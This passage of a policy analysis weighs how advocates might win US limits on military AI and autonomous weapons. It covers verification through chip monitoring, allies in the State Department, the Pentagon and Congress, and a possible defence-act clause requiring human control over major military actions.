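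For the argument inside Washington, some of the differences between AI and older weapons matter more than others.

AI is a general-purpose technology. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions, concludes that restricting military AI while allowing civilian AI is extremely difficult, because both rely on the same models and hardware. This makes it much harder to ban any capability. It is less of a problem for rules on use, because a requirement that an officer approve a strike applies whichever model suggested the target.

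Private companies build the technology, and on balance this hurts the arms-control side, because a company can testify but can't stop the programme. The testimony may help, since AI companies often know more than the Pentagon about their own models, whereas the Pentagon had most of the facts about its landmines. But a company has less leverage than Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary had over nuclear testing. Her laboratories had no competitors outside the government, while the Pentagon could replace Anthropic with other suppliers.

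The military value of AI is still rising, which hurts advocates' chances. *The Tragedy of Productivity* attributes some of the restraint on chemical and biological weapons to their limited usefulness. Advocates sometimes hope to ban a weapon before the services depend on it. This worked with the Army's blinding laser rifle but failed with multiple warheads on missiles, which the Pentagon wanted much more. Acting early therefore seems to help only when the weapon is not very useful to the military.

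Verification is harder too. Inspectors can count missiles and measure uranium, but software is easy to copy and hide. Hatz's review includes Mauricio Baker's more hopeful argument that inspectors could focus on the advanced chips needed to train large models. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) similarly suggests that a nuclear-style international structure might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to acquire and dependent on physical assets others can monitor. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and inspecting them would not help once somebody had released a trained model.

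Weak verification would hurt a frontier treaty more than it would hurt anything else advocates might request. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that states may refuse limits if they cannot trust rivals to accept the same ones. DiNanno, who heads arms control at State, told the Senate that arms-control agreements must be verifiable and enforceable, and that without this "we are only pursuing the illusion of security." He would thus make the Pentagon's best argument against the treaty himself. A non-binding norm or an exchange of information needs much less checking, because a country that keeps its word gives up very little if the other side cheats.

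More parts of the government also have a say over AI than did over landmines. That could help, since the Energy Department's support was decisive for the test ban, and another department might provide similar support for a limit on AI. The economic departments do not always agree. Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick have publicly differed over restrictions on selling AI chips to China, but that dispute is about trade, and neither man has proposed a limit on the American military. Involving more departments helps the arms-control side only if at least one of them wants the limit, and each additional department is another that can object.

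### Why work with State anyway

State's diplomats write the American proposals and know what wording other governments will accept. That skill is most useful when a president suddenly wants an agreement and a draft already exists, as ACDA's did for the limited test ban in 1963.

The talks on autonomous weapons could offer a similar opening. JURIST reported that the CCW's expert group will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The next American president takes office weeks after that work is due to finish. The new president can accept a strong rule on human control if the draft still contains one, even if it is marked as disputed. If American negotiators have removed the rule, other governments will have to start negotiating it again.

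Advocates can also tell American diplomats where allies stand. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots told Edwards that 130 countries support a binding instrument and about a dozen oppose it. A sympathetic official could use those numbers to warn that the United States is isolated. The warning would be more persuasive if it came from allies that American forces fight beside, and the Pentagon will ask which of them would accept the limit in wartime.

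Still, State's own institutions are not pushing in this direction. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment noted that the Bureau of Emerging Threats would build on a technology envoy created under Biden, but thought the bureau's exact role was unclear. DiNanno has since described it mostly in terms of threats from adversaries. He said the bureau would penalize those who use AI maliciously, and did not mention limits on American systems. Advocates will probably make more progress with the career lawyers who attend the CCW talks than with the bureau whose remit includes AI.

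### Where else to spend the effort

Pentagon insiders are probably advocates' most valuable allies, because no documented win came from diplomats alone. The most likely recruits are the people who test autonomous weapons, the lawyers who review them and the officers whose troops would operate beside them. They have professional reasons to dislike a weapon that fails unpredictably. But they can be fired, as Timothy Connolly was in 1996 after he publicly backed a landmine ban, so advocates should ask them for technical evidence rather than expect them to lead a campaign.

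Retired officers can speak more freely than serving ones but have less influence. The generals who wrote to Clinton in 1996 gave him military backing for a landmine ban, and he still sided with the serving chiefs. A letter from retired commanders is easy to organise and might help a president who already wants to overrule the Pentagon defend that decision. Opponents can find retired commanders of their own, as they did in the landmine debate.

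Advocates would gain the most by winning over the White House, which makes the final decision, but it is currently among the hardest places to win. Trump's agreement with Xi offers a small opening. Advocates could ask the administration to put what Bessent announced in writing and specify which military actions count as major.

Congress looks more promising than it did a year ago. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Hearings could reveal disagreements inside the Pentagon that otherwise come out only through leaks. Committees could ask for test results for autonomous weapons and question the chiefs under oath.

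*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) argues that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. The election does little to make a treaty on frontier AI more likely, because ratification needs two thirds of the Senate.

The annual defence act offers a way around part of this problem, because a president who dislikes one clause has to veto the whole bill. Congress used the act in December 2024 to require human control over nuclear decisions. It could now add Bessent's principle that AI must not be autonomous in major military actions, and Trump would find it awkward to veto something his treasury secretary just called an achievement. Congress could also make the Autonomous Warfare Command's funding depend on testing, as its 1992 law made the laboratories justify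 each nuclear test.

A clause of this kind has perhaps a 35 percent chance of becoming law by January 2029. It would probably stay close to existing Pentagon practice, but a later president could not cancel it with a memo. Defining "major" would be the hard part. If the Pentagon writes the definition, a swarm of drones that chooses its own targets might not count as major.
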